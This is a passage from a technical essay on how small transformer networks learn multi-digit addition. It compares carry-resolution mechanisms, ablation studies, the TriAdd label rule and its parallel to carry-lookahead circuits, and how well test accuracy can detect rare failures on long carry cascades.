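A look-back of one pair would fail far more often, on 17.4% of five-digit questions. It would make an error whenever a pair that sums to nine sits just to the left of a pair that produces a carry. This pattern can occur at four places, each with a probability of 0.045. The failure rate is slightly below the total of 0.18 because some questions contain the pattern twice.

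The two methods also use different numbers of heads. If a head is counted once for each position where it matters, looking back one pair takes ten heads: one for A_0, two for each of A_1 to A_4, and one for A_5. Looking back two pairs takes 14. Quirke and colleagues found 15 in their one-layer network, and the map of the second network that Quirke and Barez trained also has 15.

| | Look-back of one pair | Look-back of two pairs | Reported for the one-layer network |
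|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on random five-digit questions | 17.4% | 1.35% | 1.26% |
| Heads in use, counted by position | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Answer to 555+446 | 0901 | 0001 | 0901 |

The failure rate and the number of heads are both evidence for a look-back of two pairs. A network with a look-back of one pair could fail on only 1.26% of questions if the test contained about one-fourteenth as many carries through nines as random questions do. The number of heads would not be enough evidence alone, because heads can share a task, but together with the failure rate it makes a look-back of one pair very unlikely. The description in the 2026 version is probably simplified to highlight what the two-layer networks add, and the example seems to follow from that simplification.

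The accuracy that Qiu and colleagues report suggests a slightly longer look-back. They tested their networks on 10,000 random questions outside the training data, so the calculation applies directly. Accuracy on addition was 89.1% with one head, 98.7% with two, 99.9% with three, and 100% with four, five or six. They do not specify whether they counted whole answers or single digits. A network that followed the rule exactly would get 98.65% of whole answers right, or about 99.8% of single digits. On either count, their three-head network exceeded the rule's accuracy by more than chance would explain.

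A fourth head may lengthen the look-back further. If it supplied one more pair, the network would fail only on cascades through three or more nines, and would get 99.9% of answers and nearly 100% of digits right. Qiu and colleagues found close to this, but Quirke and colleagues found that adding a fourth or fifth head to a single layer did not lower the loss. Qiu and colleagues' MLP had 2,048 hidden units, which may have helped it handle the additional combinations, but neither group tested this.

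## How two layers divide the adding and the carrying

The heads in a second layer can read results that the first layer computed. Kruthoff argues that two-layer networks use this to split addition into stages, each handled by its own part of the network.

### Five classes of question

Kruthoff's main networks are encoders with two heads per layer and 128 hidden neurons in each MLP. A hidden neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes between its two matrices. The data are all 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers, zero included, whose sum is below 1,000. Each network trains on 30% of these pairs, leaving the rest for testing. Kruthoff trained six networks that differ only in their random starting point.

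He sorts the questions into five classes by where the answer needs a carried one. His labels count digits from the left, so "1" means the pair of tens digits and "2" means the pair of units digits.

| Label | Tens pair | Units pair | Answer digits that need a carried one | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 9 or less | 9 or less | none | 123+456=579 | 33.2% |
| C@1 | 10 or more | 9 or less | hundreds | 151+262=413 | 22.3% |
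| C@2 | 8 or less | 10 or more | tens | 128+345=473 | 22.3% |
| C all | 10 or more | 10 or more | hundreds, tens | 178+256=434 | 18.2% |
| C all con. | exactly 9 | 10 or more | hundreds, tens | 148+256=404 | 4.0% |

The shares come from counting the pairs. The last class contains the cascades, in which the carry from the units passes through a single nine. Kruthoff reports ablation accuracy separately for each class and each answer digit, which is useful because a network that failed on every cascade would still get 96% of the answers right.

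### From digit sums to carried ones

To compute 148+256=404, the attention heads in the first layer bring together the digits of each pair: 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 8 and 6. The first MLP then sorts the sums by whether they reach 10. The hundreds sum of 3 does not, the units sum of 14 does, and the tens sum of 9 is a special case. At this stage the network has processed each pair separately, and no position has the carry from a lower place.

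The attention in the second layer supplies the carry information. The tens position needs the fact that the units pair makes a carry. The hundreds position needs that fact too, along with the fact that the tens pair sums to 9. After this step, each position has its own sum and an indication of whether to add one. The final MLP then adds the carries, turning the 3 into 4 and the 9 into 0 and leaving the 4 in the units unchanged.

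Kruthoff compares this to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. A full adder consists of two half-adders. He matches the first layer to the first half-adder, the second attention block to the wiring that takes a carry to the next place, and the final MLP to the gate that adds the incoming carry to the sum.

The comparison is less helpful for cascades. In a chain of full adders, the carry moves one place at a time, so the hundreds result depends on the carry from the tens, which depends on the carry from the units. The network has only one attention layer left after sorting the sums, so the hundreds position has to get information from both lower pairs in a single step.

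### Removing the decision head

One of the two heads in the second layer, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, moves information from lower places to the current one. When he ablated it, the digits that need a carried one stayed correct, while the others were either correct or off by exactly one. The network could still add digit pairs, but it sometimes added a one where none was due.

The network's internal vectors show where the confusion comes from. In both 151+262 and 178+256, the tens digits sum to 10 or more, but only the second sum has a 1 carried into the tens. The second layer of the intact network separates these two classes, but they overlap when the decision head is removed. Removing the other head changes the details of how the vectors are arranged, but the classes stay separate.

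This is good evidence that the head supplies the information about carries, but I think the word "decision" overstates its role. In 178+256, the first MLP has already computed that the units pair sums to at least 10, so the head only has to move that result to the tens position. The carry is still undecided at that point only when a pair sums to 9.

The direction of the errors is also hard to interpret. Without the head, the final MLP receives vectors unlike any it received in training, so it may be an accident whether it adds a one too often or too rarely. The errors are always off by one, which is more informative than their direction. Activation patching would test the account more directly. If the account is right, copying the head's output at the tens position from the run on 178+256 into the run on 171+252=423 should raise the tens digit of the answer from 2 to 3.

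### Removing the final MLP

When Kruthoff ablated the final MLP instead, digits that need no carried one stayed 90 to 96% correct, while nearly all digits that do need one became wrong. To find out what kind of errors these were, he computed a "corrected accuracy". For each digit that needs a carried one, he added 1 to the network's output, turning 9 into 0, and compared the result with the right answer. For example, a network that omits the carry in 128+345=473 gives 463, and adding 1 to the incorrect 6 in the tens place gives the correct 7.

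For digits that don't need a carried one, he subtracted 1 instead, which detects carried ones that the network added by mistake. If the ordinary accuracy and the corrected accuracy add up to 1, every wrong digit is off by exactly one. The corrected accuracy was high where the ordinary accuracy had fallen sharply, so the network had left out the carried one and done everything else correctly.

The account predicts these particular errors, so this is stronger evidence than most ablations provide. The unembedding can read the base add correctly without the final MLP, so the earlier parts of the network must already have computed it and stored it in nearly the same form as a finished answer.

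### The neurons that add the one

The whole MLP may do more than add carried ones, so Kruthoff looked for the neurons that add them. Finding the right neurons should give an accuracy of 1 on digits that need no carried one and, on digits that do, an accuracy of 0 and a corrected accuracy of 1. He identified about 86 such neurons out of 128 in the main model.

The division also appears in the weights alone. Each hidden neuron's list of incoming weights determines what activates it. Kruthoff used singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, to find the main directions in which these lists differ. He then plotted the neurons along the first two directions and marked those most active for each class and answer digit. Neurons at one end of the leading direction were active when a carried one was due, and those at the other end when it was not. A neuron's position along this direction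 indicates how important it is for carrying.

Similar numbers come from other models in which he looked for such a set:

| Model | Hidden neurons in the final MLP | Carrying neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, three digits | 128 | about 86 | 67% |
| Encoder, four digits | 128 | about 94 | 73% |
| Decoder, three digits | 128 | about 92 | 72% |
| Encoder, three digits, wider MLP | 512 | about 282 | 55% |
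| Encoder, three digits, widest MLP | 1,024 | about 650 | 63% |

In every case, more than half of the layer takes part in adding the 1. So much of it may be needed because the network represents digits as vectors, and the step from 3 to 4 may be in a different direction from the step from 8 to 9. The MLP has to produce as many as ten different steps, each only when a carry is due.

Kruthoff describes these neurons as rotating each vector towards the correct output. To show this, he compared questions with the same answer, some with carries and some without. In the intact model, their vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Without the carrying neurons, they separate according to whether the question involves a carry.

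The final MLP starts to take on this role early in training. Kruthoff ablated it after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and correlated the resulting accuracies with those of a network that cannot carry. The correlation began to rise at the same time as a kink in the test loss. After the kink, the loss fell at a roughly constant exponential rate for a long time, and the correlation had reached 0.98 by the end of the 1,000 epochs. Unlike the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition, this development is visible in the loss.

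### What the internal vectors look like

PCA plots of the two-layer networks support the same order of events. At the tens position after the first layer, C@1 and C all lie together because their tens pairs sum to at least 10, and NC and C@2 lie together because most of theirs sum to less than 10. After the second layer's attention, C@2, C all and C all con. lie on one side because their tens digit needs a carried one, and NC and C@1 lie on the other. All six main runs show this change.

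One-layer encoders show only the first grouping. Kruthoff found that their vectors separate by whether a pair reaches 10, and even follow the order of the answer digits from 0 to 9, but never separate by whether the digit needs a carried one. Because the networks had the same task and data, this difference suggests that the second grouping depends on having a second layer, and that PCA would not show it in every network that has learned to add.

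In one two-layer model, the vectors at the tens position formed a pentagon after the second layer's attention. Each corner holds two digits that differ by 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, in that order around the figure. We can describe this by giving digit d the angle

72° × d

Counting from 0 to 4 goes once round the circle, and 5 lands on the same point as 0, so the two main directions give the digit only modulo 5. A third direction separates the digits below 5 from the rest, and also questions that need a carried 1 from those that don't.

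Kruthoff labelled the points by the correct answer digit. With these labels, the pentagon for questions with a carried one is rotated by one corner relative to the pentagon for questions without. We should expect this rotation if the corners represent the base add. An answer digit of 4 comes from a base add of 4 when no carry arrives and from a base add of 3 when one does, so the same answer appears at neighbouring corners. If the network had already added the carried one, the two pentagons would coincide. The picture therefore supports the claim that the base add and the carry are both present at this point but that the network adds them later, in the final MLP.

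Kruthoff found pentagons in other models too, including a rough one in a decoder, but many of his networks arrange their digits differently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small multiplication model, cites a 2025 finding by Bai and colleagues that digits also form a pentagonal prism in multiplication, with ten corners, one for each digit. In the 2026 model's format, a space precedes each answer digit, and the vectors at these spaces encode the incoming carry as a position on a ring. Multiplication can produce many different carry values, and questions with more carries cover more of the ring.

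### What changes from model to model

The division into stages is fairly stable across Kruthoff's training settings, but the part of the network that does each job can change. All six runs without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reached perfect accuracy. In only one of them did ablating the whole final MLP remove the carries and leave the rest of the addition intact. In the other five, he had to find the carrying neurons first and ablate only those. The same was true of most runs with 1,024 hidden neurons, where ablating the whole MLP lowered accuracy on every kind of question.

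With only 10% of the data for training, one network moved the carry information earlier. Its first-layer attention already brought information about the next lower pair to the current position, and its second-layer attention did not separate questions that need a carried one from those that don't. The final MLP still added the one. In some other runs with this setting, removing about 64 selected neurons left non-carry sums intact but reduced accuracy on carries only to 57%, and the network left out the one in the remaining 43%. Kruthoff counts this as the same method. Carrying seems to depend on these neurons, but some other part of the network must be able to do much of the job without them.

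Three-layer encoders have no single decision head. The second layer already starts to sort questions by whether they need a carried 1, and ablating any one head in the last two layers has no significant effect on accuracy. In some runs, Kruthoff reproduced the effect of removing the decision head by ablating all of the second layer's attention along with one of the two heads in the third. Quirke and colleagues also report that no single node is necessary for delivering the carry in their models. A single decision head therefore seems to be a feature of networks with little capacity to distribute the computation.

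The final MLP of a three-layer encoder still adds most carried ones. Without it, the hundreds digit in class C@1 is correct in 19% of questions and exactly one too low in the other 81%. The tens digit in a cascade is an exception and stays 99% correct. This digit is always 0, because a digit sum of 9 plus the carried one makes 10. The earlier layers evidently handle this case separately, which they can do because they mark a sum of 9 as special.

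Decoders show the same division. Ablating the decision head again leaves carry sums correct, while the other sums come out either correct or off by one. Ablating the other second-layer head, which brings in the sum at the current place, reduces accuracy on all carry sums to 34%. When Kruthoff removed the roughly 92 carrying neurons, every digit that needs no carried one stayed correct. The hundreds digit lost its carried one in 73% of the questions that needed it, so the set is not quite complete.

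The split between adding and carrying can also appear between two heads of a single layer. *Position Coupling* compares the attention maps of a trained one-layer, two-head network with those of the network that Cho, Cha and colleagues built by hand, and finds a striking similarity. They conclude that training produces one component that adds without carries and another that predicts the carries. This conclusion rests on attention maps, which are weaker evidence than Kruthoff's ablations.

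### Carrying without an MLP

In Kruthoff's networks, the MLPs sort the sums and add the carried 1, but a network can do both with attention alone. Callum McDougall (2023) published a series of small trained networks for readers to analyze in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*. One was an adder with two layers, three heads per layer and no MLP. He gave a short solution the following month in *Mech Interp Challenge: October*.

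To find out whether a digit pair makes a carry, a head in the first layer ranks the digits in this order:

0 > 9 > 1 > 8 > 2 > 7 > 3 > 6 > 4 > 5

The head attends to whichever digit of the pair comes first in the ranking. If that digit is 5 or more, the pair produces a carry. For example, the head attends to the 8 in 3 and 8, which produce a carry, and to the 2 in 2 and 7, which don't.

The rule gives the right result for all 100 digit pairs. The ranking orders digits by their distance from 4.5. A pair sums to more than 9 exactly when the digit further from 4.5 is 5 or more. Two different digits at the same distance from 4.5, such as 2 and 7, sum to 9 and make no carry, so the ranking breaks these ties in favour of the lower digit. Two equal digits need no ranking, because they make a carry exactly when the digit is 5 or more.

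The head's weights depend on the digits, so the softmax makes the comparison. A head with fixed weights on both digits could not do this. The head can then write one vector for a high digit and another for a low one. McDougall found that the carry was a single direction in the residual stream at the end of the first layer.

Other first-layer heads collect the sum. Some attend equally to both digits, while others reverse the carry head's ranking and pick up the digit it leaves out. By the end of the first layer, the network represents the sum modulo 10 as a point on a circle. By the end of the second, the ten answer digits are 36° apart around a circle, and the network outputs the digit whose angle is closest.

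Between these two stages, the network has to rotate the point by 36° if there is a carry. Adding a "carry" vector wouldn't work, because it would shift all ten points in the same direction instead of rotating them around the circle. McDougall suggests the network may use trigonometric identities, but he didn't have time to verify this.

Attention could do it in the following way. The second-layer heads mostly attend to their own position. Suppose one of them writes a copy of the point p, turned by 90° to give p′, with a strength a that depends on the carry. The result is

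p + a p′

which lies at an angle of arctan(a) from p. With a = 0 the point stays where it is, and with a ≈ 0.73 it turns by 36°. The new point is further from the centre, but that doesn't matter if only the angle determines the answer. This is a possible mechanism, and nobody has shown that the trained network uses it. McDougall found the second-layer heads less important than two of the first-layer heads, and thinks they mainly tidy up the first layer's results.

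Kruthoff's networks add a carried one in the final MLP, but the transformer architecture doesn't require this. In his solution, McDougall deliberately leaves out carries that continue through a further place, suggesting only that the second layer probably handles them.

### How many nines the evidence covers

In three-digit sums below 1,000, a carry can pass through at most one pair of digits that sums to nine, because only the tens pair lies between the units and the hundreds. The one-layer rule in Quirke and Barez's network, which uses the two pairs below the current one, would answer all 500,500 questions correctly. Perfect accuracy on this task therefore doesn't show that two layers can resolve longer cascades.

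Kruthoff's four-digit encoder provides a better test. In 1445+2555=4000, the carry passes through two nines before it reaches the thousands. About 0.4% of the roughly 50 million questions are of this kind, and the one-layer rule would get them wrong. The four-digit task has thirteen classes instead of five, and one consists of exactly these cascades. Kruthoff reports perfect accuracy. When he ablated the final MLP, every digit that needed a carried one became wrong, and adding 1 corrected them all. This result comes from a single run, but it shows that a two-layer network can go beyond the one-layer rule.

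One attention layer could handle two nines in at least two ways. One is to have the head attend to the nearest lower pair that does not sum to 9, since that pair determines the carry. For example, at the thousands position, the hundreds, tens and units pairs could have attention scores of 15, 10 and 5, with the hundreds or tens score dropping to 0 if that pair sums to 9. The softmax would then put about 99% of the weight on the correct pair in every case.

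Alternatively, the head could keep its attention weights fixed, and the final MLP could determine the carry from the weighted total. Suppose a pair contributes +1 if it makes a carry, 0 if it sums to 9 and −1 otherwise, and the weights on the hundreds, tens and units pairs are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A carry then reaches the thousands place exactly when the total is positive. For 1445+2555 the total is 0 + 0 + 1/7. If the units made no carry, it would be 0 or −1/7, so the MLP has to detect a difference as small as 1/7. This difference roughly halves with each further place, and is 1/31 for six-digit numbers.

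Kruthoff notes that, in each class, the decision head in the four-digit model puts most of its attention on the lower-place digit relevant to that class. This favours the search, because with fixed weights the attention would not depend on the class. However, his PCA plots show less clean separation at the thousands position, where three lower pairs matter, than elsewhere. A weighted total would produce that, but an imperfect search might too. Changing the tens pair's sum from 8 to 9 and checking whether the attention moves to the units would help distinguish the two.

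After Kruthoff added 100 six-digit sums to the three-digit training data, a two-layer encoder got 93% of six-digit sums right. However, ablating its final MLP no longer removed only the carries. Cascades through four nines, the longest possible at that length, occur in fewer than one in 20,000 random sums, so this accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the network can resolve them.

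## An exact left-to-right method for carries that run through nines

A decoder that writes its answer from the left has to output the top digit as soon as the question ends, even though that digit may depend on the units pair. The one-layer network looks at only two lower pairs and gets longer cascades wrong. Quirke and colleagues describe a method that finds the right carry no matter how many nines the carry runs through, and they report that their accurate two-layer networks use it.

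### Three labels and a rule for combining them

The method begins by giving each digit pair a label, the three-valued carry (ST), which depends on that pair alone:

- carry (C) if the pair sums to 10 or more
- undecided (U) if it sums to exactly 9
- no carry (N) if it sums to 8 or less

The units pair is an exception. No carry arrives there, so a units sum of 9 counts as no carry. Without this convention, a question in which every pair sums to 9 would stay undecided.

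These are the same three values that Quirke and Barez assigned to the middle head of their one-layer network. The new part is a rule for combining the labels of different places, which Quirke and colleagues call TriAdd. It keeps the higher place's label unless that label is undecided, and then takes the lower place's label instead. With ⊕ for TriAdd, x for the higher place and y for the lower:

x ⊕ y = x if x is C or N

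x ⊕ y = y if x is U

The resolved carry (SV) is the true carry out of a place once all lower places are taken into account:

SV_n = ST_n ⊕ ST_(n−1) ⊕ … ⊕ ST_0

The units label is always C or N, so the resolved carry is too. Counting C as 1 and N as 0, each answer digit above the units is

A_n = (base add at place n + SV_(n−1)) modulo 10

The units digit is just its base add, and the top answer digit is the resolved carry out of the highest pair.

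To find the carry out of a place, start there and move down to the first pair of digits that does not sum to 9. If that pair sums to 10 or more, its carry travels up through the nines above it. If it sums to 8 or less, it produces no carry and stops any carry from further down.

### The same nines resolved in two ways

In 44445+55556=100001, a carry from the units passes through four nines:

| Place | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
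|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 |
| Base add | | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Three-valued carry | | U | U | U | U | C |
| Resolved carry out of the place | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resolved carry from the place below | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Answer digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The resolved carry at the units is C. At the tens it is U ⊕ C = C, and the same step repeats at the hundreds and the two places above. Each of the four nines therefore receives a 1 and becomes 0, and the carry out of place 4 gives the leading 1.

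Now change only the units pair, to 4 and 5. The question is 44444+55555=99999, or 099999 in the fixed format:

| Place | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Base add | | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three-valued carry | | U | U | U | U | N |
| Resolved carry out of the place | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolved carry from the place below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
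| Answer digit | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The four higher pairs and their labels are the same in both questions. In the second question, the units pair sums to 9, which counts as no carry, so each U ⊕ N gives N and the nines stay as they are.

### Why the labels can be combined in any grouping

The network reads the highest digit pair first and the units last. A method that had to begin at the units could not start combining labels until the whole question had arrived. TriAdd avoids this because it is associative, which means that for any three labels

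(x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z)

Both sides equal the first decided label among x, y and z, reading from the left, or U if all three are undecided. Neighbouring labels can therefore be merged in any grouping, but their order still matters, since C ⊕ N is C and N ⊕ C is N.

A network could therefore keep a running value as the pairs arrive. For 44445+55556, this value would be U after each of the first four pairs and C after the last, which gives the top digit immediately. For 54321+77779, it would be C after the first pair, and no later pair could change it.

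One running value is not enough for the other digits. In 54321+77779, the highest pair fixes this value, so it contains no information about the carry out of place 3, which is needed to compute A_4. But the digits can share partial results. For instance, ST_1 ⊕ ST_0 is the last part of the resolved carries for A_2, A_3, A_4 and A_5.

The 2024 version of Quirke and colleagues' paper contains two variants of TriAdd. Neither is associative, so the result can depend on which pairs are combined first. The main formula turns any undecided result into no carry. Applied to the hundreds and tens of 445+555=1000, it gives N, and the carry from the units can no longer change the result. The lookup table in the appendix combines U with N to give U. In 445+545=990, the pairs sum to 9, 8 and 10. The table gives U for the hundreds and tens, which the units then turn into a carry that does not exist. Both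 variants are correct if the combining starts at the units, as it does in the nested formula that accompanies them.

### Generate, propagate and kill

Designers of adding machines faced the same problem long before transformers existed. In the simplest adder, each place needs the carry from the place below, so a carry may have to pass through every place one at a time. Charles Babbage recognized this delay in the mid-1800s and designed carry-anticipating mechanisms for his analytical engine, which he never built. Electronic carry-lookahead adders work out in advance how an incoming carry would affect each place, then combine this information across places.

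*EE460 Class Notes* (2018), a set of university lecture slides on adders, list three signals for this purpose: propagate, generate and kill. They correspond exactly to the three labels:

| Label | Circuit signal | Decimal digit pair | Pair of binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | generate | sums to 10 or more | 1 and 1 |
| Undecided | propagate | sums to 9 | 1 and 0 |
| No carry | kill | sums to 8 or less | 0 and 0 |

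The rule for combining two neighbouring groups of places is also the same. The course slides *Advanced Digital Design* give it in a form equivalent to

G = G_high or (P_high and G_low)

P = P_high and P_low

Here G means that a group generates a carry, and P means that it propagates one. The combined group generates a carry if the higher part does, or if the higher part propagates and the lower part generates. It propagates only if both parts do. This rule is TriAdd with two true-or-false signals instead of one three-valued label. A circuit also needs a value for the carry into the lowest place, and setting it to 0 has the same effect as counting a units sum of 9 as no carry.

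Because the combining is associative, engineers can arrange it as a tree, merging neighbouring places into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the delay as order log(N) for N places. For 16 places, a tree needs four rounds of merging, whereas a chain needs 15 sequential steps.

If each step merges only two labels, a two-layer transformer has too few successive steps even for that tree. But an attention head can read many positions at once, and an MLP can respond to many inputs, so one step may resolve several labels. The network could search for the nearest lower pair that doesn't sum to 9, or add up the labels with weights that shrink from place to place, as discussed for Kruthoff's four-digit encoder. The comparison with circuits therefore explains why the labels are sufficient, but gives little information about how the network is wired.

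### Two explanations that came first

Quirke and colleagues arrived at the three labels after giving up two other explanations of their five-digit network. The first kept the separate facts from the one-layer account, make carry and sum-is-nine, and extended them to every place. The top digit would then be 1 if any of these holds:

- The pair at place 4 makes a carry.
- Place 4 sums to 9 and place 3 makes a carry.
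- Places 4 and 3 sum to 9 and place 2 makes a carry.
- Places 4 to 2 sum to 9 and place 1 makes a carry.
- Places 4 to 1 sum to 9 and the units make a carry.

This formula is correct. They dropped it because their ablations had traced A_5 to only five attention heads and five MLP layers, which seemed too few for so many separate calculations. I don't find this a strong reason. A digit pair can't both make a carry and sum to nine, so the two facts have exactly three possible combinations, which are the three labels. The two explanations differ only if the network computes the two facts in separate nodes.

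The second explanation was more compact, and Quirke and colleagues found it elegant, but the network doesn't follow it. In this design, each node would store the whole sum of a pair, from 0 to 18, and the network would then add the carries from lower places to these sums. It would have computed every digit of the answer by the equals sign. The actual network still computes the base adds one at a time while it writes the answer. Training doesn't require it to finish earlier, because at the equals sign it only needs to determine whether A_5 is 0 or 1.

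### Which node computes what

For one five-digit, two-layer network, Quirke and colleagues assigned a role to each attention head and MLP that their account requires. The equals sign is at position 11, and the network produces A_5 there because it writes no plus sign before the answer. It uses nodes only at positions 8 to 16. The table lists the main roles in order of position. All the heads in it are in the first layer and are numbered from 0.

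| Position | Token there | Carry information | Base add | Answer digits affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | D'_2 | Head 1 and MLP: three-valued carry of place 2 | | A_5, A_4 |
| 9 | D'_1 | Head 1 and MLP: three-valued carry of place 1 | | A_5, A_4, A_3 |
| 10 | D'_0 | Head 1 and MLP: resolved carry out of place 1 | | A_5, A_4, A_3, A_2 |
| 11 | = | Head 2: three-valued carry of one pair; head 1: a combined carry value | | A_5 |
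| 12 | A_5 | Head 1: a combined carry value | place 4 | A_4 |
| 13 | A_4 | Head 1: a combined carry value | place 3 | A_3 |
| 14 | A_3 | Head 1: carry of place 1, with help from position 10 | place 2 | A_2 |
| 15 | A_2 | Head 1 and MLP: make carry of place 0 | place 1 | A_1 |
| 16 | A_1 | | place 0 | A_0 |

At positions 8, 9 and 10, the network processes a pair as soon as its second digit arrives. The pairs at places 4 and 3 are complete at positions 6 and 7, but the network uses no nodes there and doesn't process these pairs until position 11. So it doesn't collect the labels in order from left to right. Another model in the same work, which adds six-digit numbers and does use a plus sign, also takes the places out of order. The order doesn't matter as long as the network keeps track of each label's place.

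From position 12 onwards, the network produces one digit at a time, computing each base add just before using it. At positions 15 and 16, heads 0 and 2 share the base add. This digit-by-digit stage resembles the staircase of the one-layer network, but that network lacked the information computed here at the early positions.

The division of work between heads and MLPs is less certain than it appears in the table. Ablating either the head or the MLP at position 9 damages the answer, but Quirke and colleagues had no tool for examining what the MLP computes, so they attribute the label to both. They suppose the MLPs store TriAdd as a lookup table with nine entries, one for each combination of two labels.

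The network's depth also limits what these nodes can do. First-layer heads read only embeddings, so those at position 11 can't read the labels that the MLPs computed at positions 8, 9 and 10. Only the second layer's attention can bring those labels to position 11, and only the last MLP can then use them, so the "combined" values in the table can't be complete at the first-layer heads the account assigns them to. The table already lists five first-layer heads at positions 8 to 11, which is the total number of heads that the ablations found A_5 depends on. Either that count leaves out the second layer's attention, or one of the listed heads isn't needed for A_5.

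### A carry that the network works out twice

Position 14 produces A_2, which depends on the resolved carry out of the tens. According to the published account, position 10 has already computed this carry. Quirke and colleagues found by activation patching that position 14 computes a carry again from D_1 and D'_1, and uses position 10's value only when the two differ.

In 00184+00056=000240, the tens digits sum to 13, so the new calculation is enough to determine that they carry. In 00144+00056=000200, the tens digits sum to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and position 14 has to get that information from position 10.

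Quirke and colleagues think this reflects the order in which the network learned. The tens pair alone gives the right carry for A_2 in about 90% of questions, so the network would learn that calculation first. Later it would learn to use the information at position 10 for the remaining cases, without removing the older calculation. This is plausible, and one could check it by examining copies of the network saved during training.

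The last column of the table suggests that position 14 is less of an exception than it seems. Suppose every position from 12 to 15 reads the next lower pair itself and relies on the early positions only for pairs further down. Then the label of place 2, from position 8, should matter for A_5 and A_4 but not for A_3, because position 13 reads that pair again. The label of place 1 should matter for A_5, A_4 and A_3, and the units carry for A_5 to A_2. The column lists exactly these digits.

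On this reading, position 10 might hold only the carry from the units. Its first-layer head can't read the label computed at position 9, so it would have to read the tens digits again for position 10 to hold the resolved carry out of the tens. One way to test this is to start with a question whose tens pair sums to 9 and whose units make no carry, then patch in the output of position 10 from a question whose units also make no carry but whose tens pair sums to 10 or more. A_2 should go up by one if position 10 holds the resolved carry out of the tens, and nothing should change if it holds only the units carry.

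Other accurate models differ in detail. They use different heads at the early positions, and some do the base add with one head per digit instead of two. Some also compute make carry separately while writing the answer, and others rely on the three-valued carry alone.

### How the accurate models were trained

Quirke and colleagues generated 64 new questions for each training step and made rare cases, such as long cascades, more common than they would be by chance. Most runs took between 15,000 and 60,000 steps, or about one to four million questions. The loss was averaged over all answer digits. A run took at most an hour on one modest graphics processor, so the difficulty was finding a suitable network, not the amount of computing.

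Training on more hard examples made the one-layer network learn faster, but its loss settled at the same level. Adding heads did not lower the loss either, nor did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals" to give the network more steps before the first answer digit.

The longer ending could not have helped, because the attention heads in a one-layer network can't use anything computed at the extra tokens. The five-digit network's loss fell from about 0.09 to below one ten-millionth with two layers of three heads each, the smallest configuration that worked.

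The 2024 version set a demanding standard for such a model. Its algorithm must be understood, all types of rare case must be identified and tested, and it may make at most one error in a million questions. These are the results for the 15 two-layer models that only add, all with three heads per layer:

| Digits per number | Models | Training steps | Failures per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
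| 5 | 2 | 15,000 and 40,000 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 15,000 to 40,000 | 2, 0, 0 and 0 |
| 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 1 each | 40,000 to 45,000 | 0 each |
| 11 | 1 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 50,000 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 60,000 | 199 |
| 15 | 1 | 80,000 | 10 |

All these rates are far below the one-layer network's 12,621. The 15-digit model did better than the 14-digit one, so the 14-digit result doesn't show that this length is too hard. The 15-digit model had a different random seed and a third more training, and its final loss was about 64 times lower. With a single run at each length, it's impossible to tell which of these mattered. Among the six-digit models, the one with two failures had trained for 15,000 steps, and another with the same seed had none after 40,000.

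Longer training also seems to produce networks that use fewer components. The two five-digit models share a seed. Counting each position separately, the one trained for 15,000 steps uses 30 heads and 16 MLPs, while the one trained for 40,000 steps uses 22 heads and 15 MLPs. The corresponding six-digit models use 31 and 29 heads, and both use 17 MLPs.

### What a million questions can detect

Even a perfect score on a million random questions can hide a failure on the longest cascades. Suppose a network for n-digit numbers fails whenever a carry runs through m or more nines. The carry can start at n − m places, so the share of random questions that it gets wrong is about

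(n − m) × 0.45 × 10^(−m)

For ten-digit numbers and m = 5, this gives 22.5 failures per million, so the test would almost certainly reveal the defect. For m = 6 it gives 1.8, and a network with the defect would still pass the test about one time in six. Zero failures are therefore good evidence that the ten-digit model handles carries through five nines, but weak evidence for six and almost none for nine, the longest possible.

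Evidence about the longest cascades has to come from questions chosen to contain them. Quirke and colleagues wrote such questions by hand, covering every type of rare case they had identified, and kept them out of the training data. For the 14-digit model, the same formula gives 450 failures per million if carries through four or more nines fail, and about 40 if only carries through five or more do. The reported 199 lies between the two, so this model may get some carries through four nines wrong, though other kinds of error could produce the same total.

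### Adding without carries

A network can also add correctly without labelling any digit pairs. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, an undated blog post, describes a transformer whose weights the author set by hand. It also writes the highest digit first, and it has 95 non-zero parameters by the author's strictest count.

This network treats the two numbers as quantities. One part of each digit's embedding is simply the value of the digit. An attention head whose weights shrink exponentially with distance provides a scale factor that falls from a billion for the first of the ten digits to 1 for the last, and starts again at the second number. Multiplying each digit by its scale factor and accumulating the results gives the total of both numbers. (Attention produces averages and not sums, so the network divides the values it compares with the total by the same count.)

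After the equals sign, the network subtracts each digit it writes from a running total, which therefore always equals the amount still to be written. To choose the next digit, it divides this amount by the value of the current place and picks the digit d for which d + 0.5 is closest to the result. This is the same as rounding down for every digit except the last, which needs separate treatment.

For the two worked examples, such a network computes 1.00001 for 44445+55556 and 0.99999 for 44444+55555 at the hundred-thousands place. The first is closer to 1.5 than to 0.5, so the digit is 1, and the second is closer to 0.5, so the digit is 0. The network doesn't have to resolve a carry, but it has to distinguish two numbers that differ by only 0.00002.

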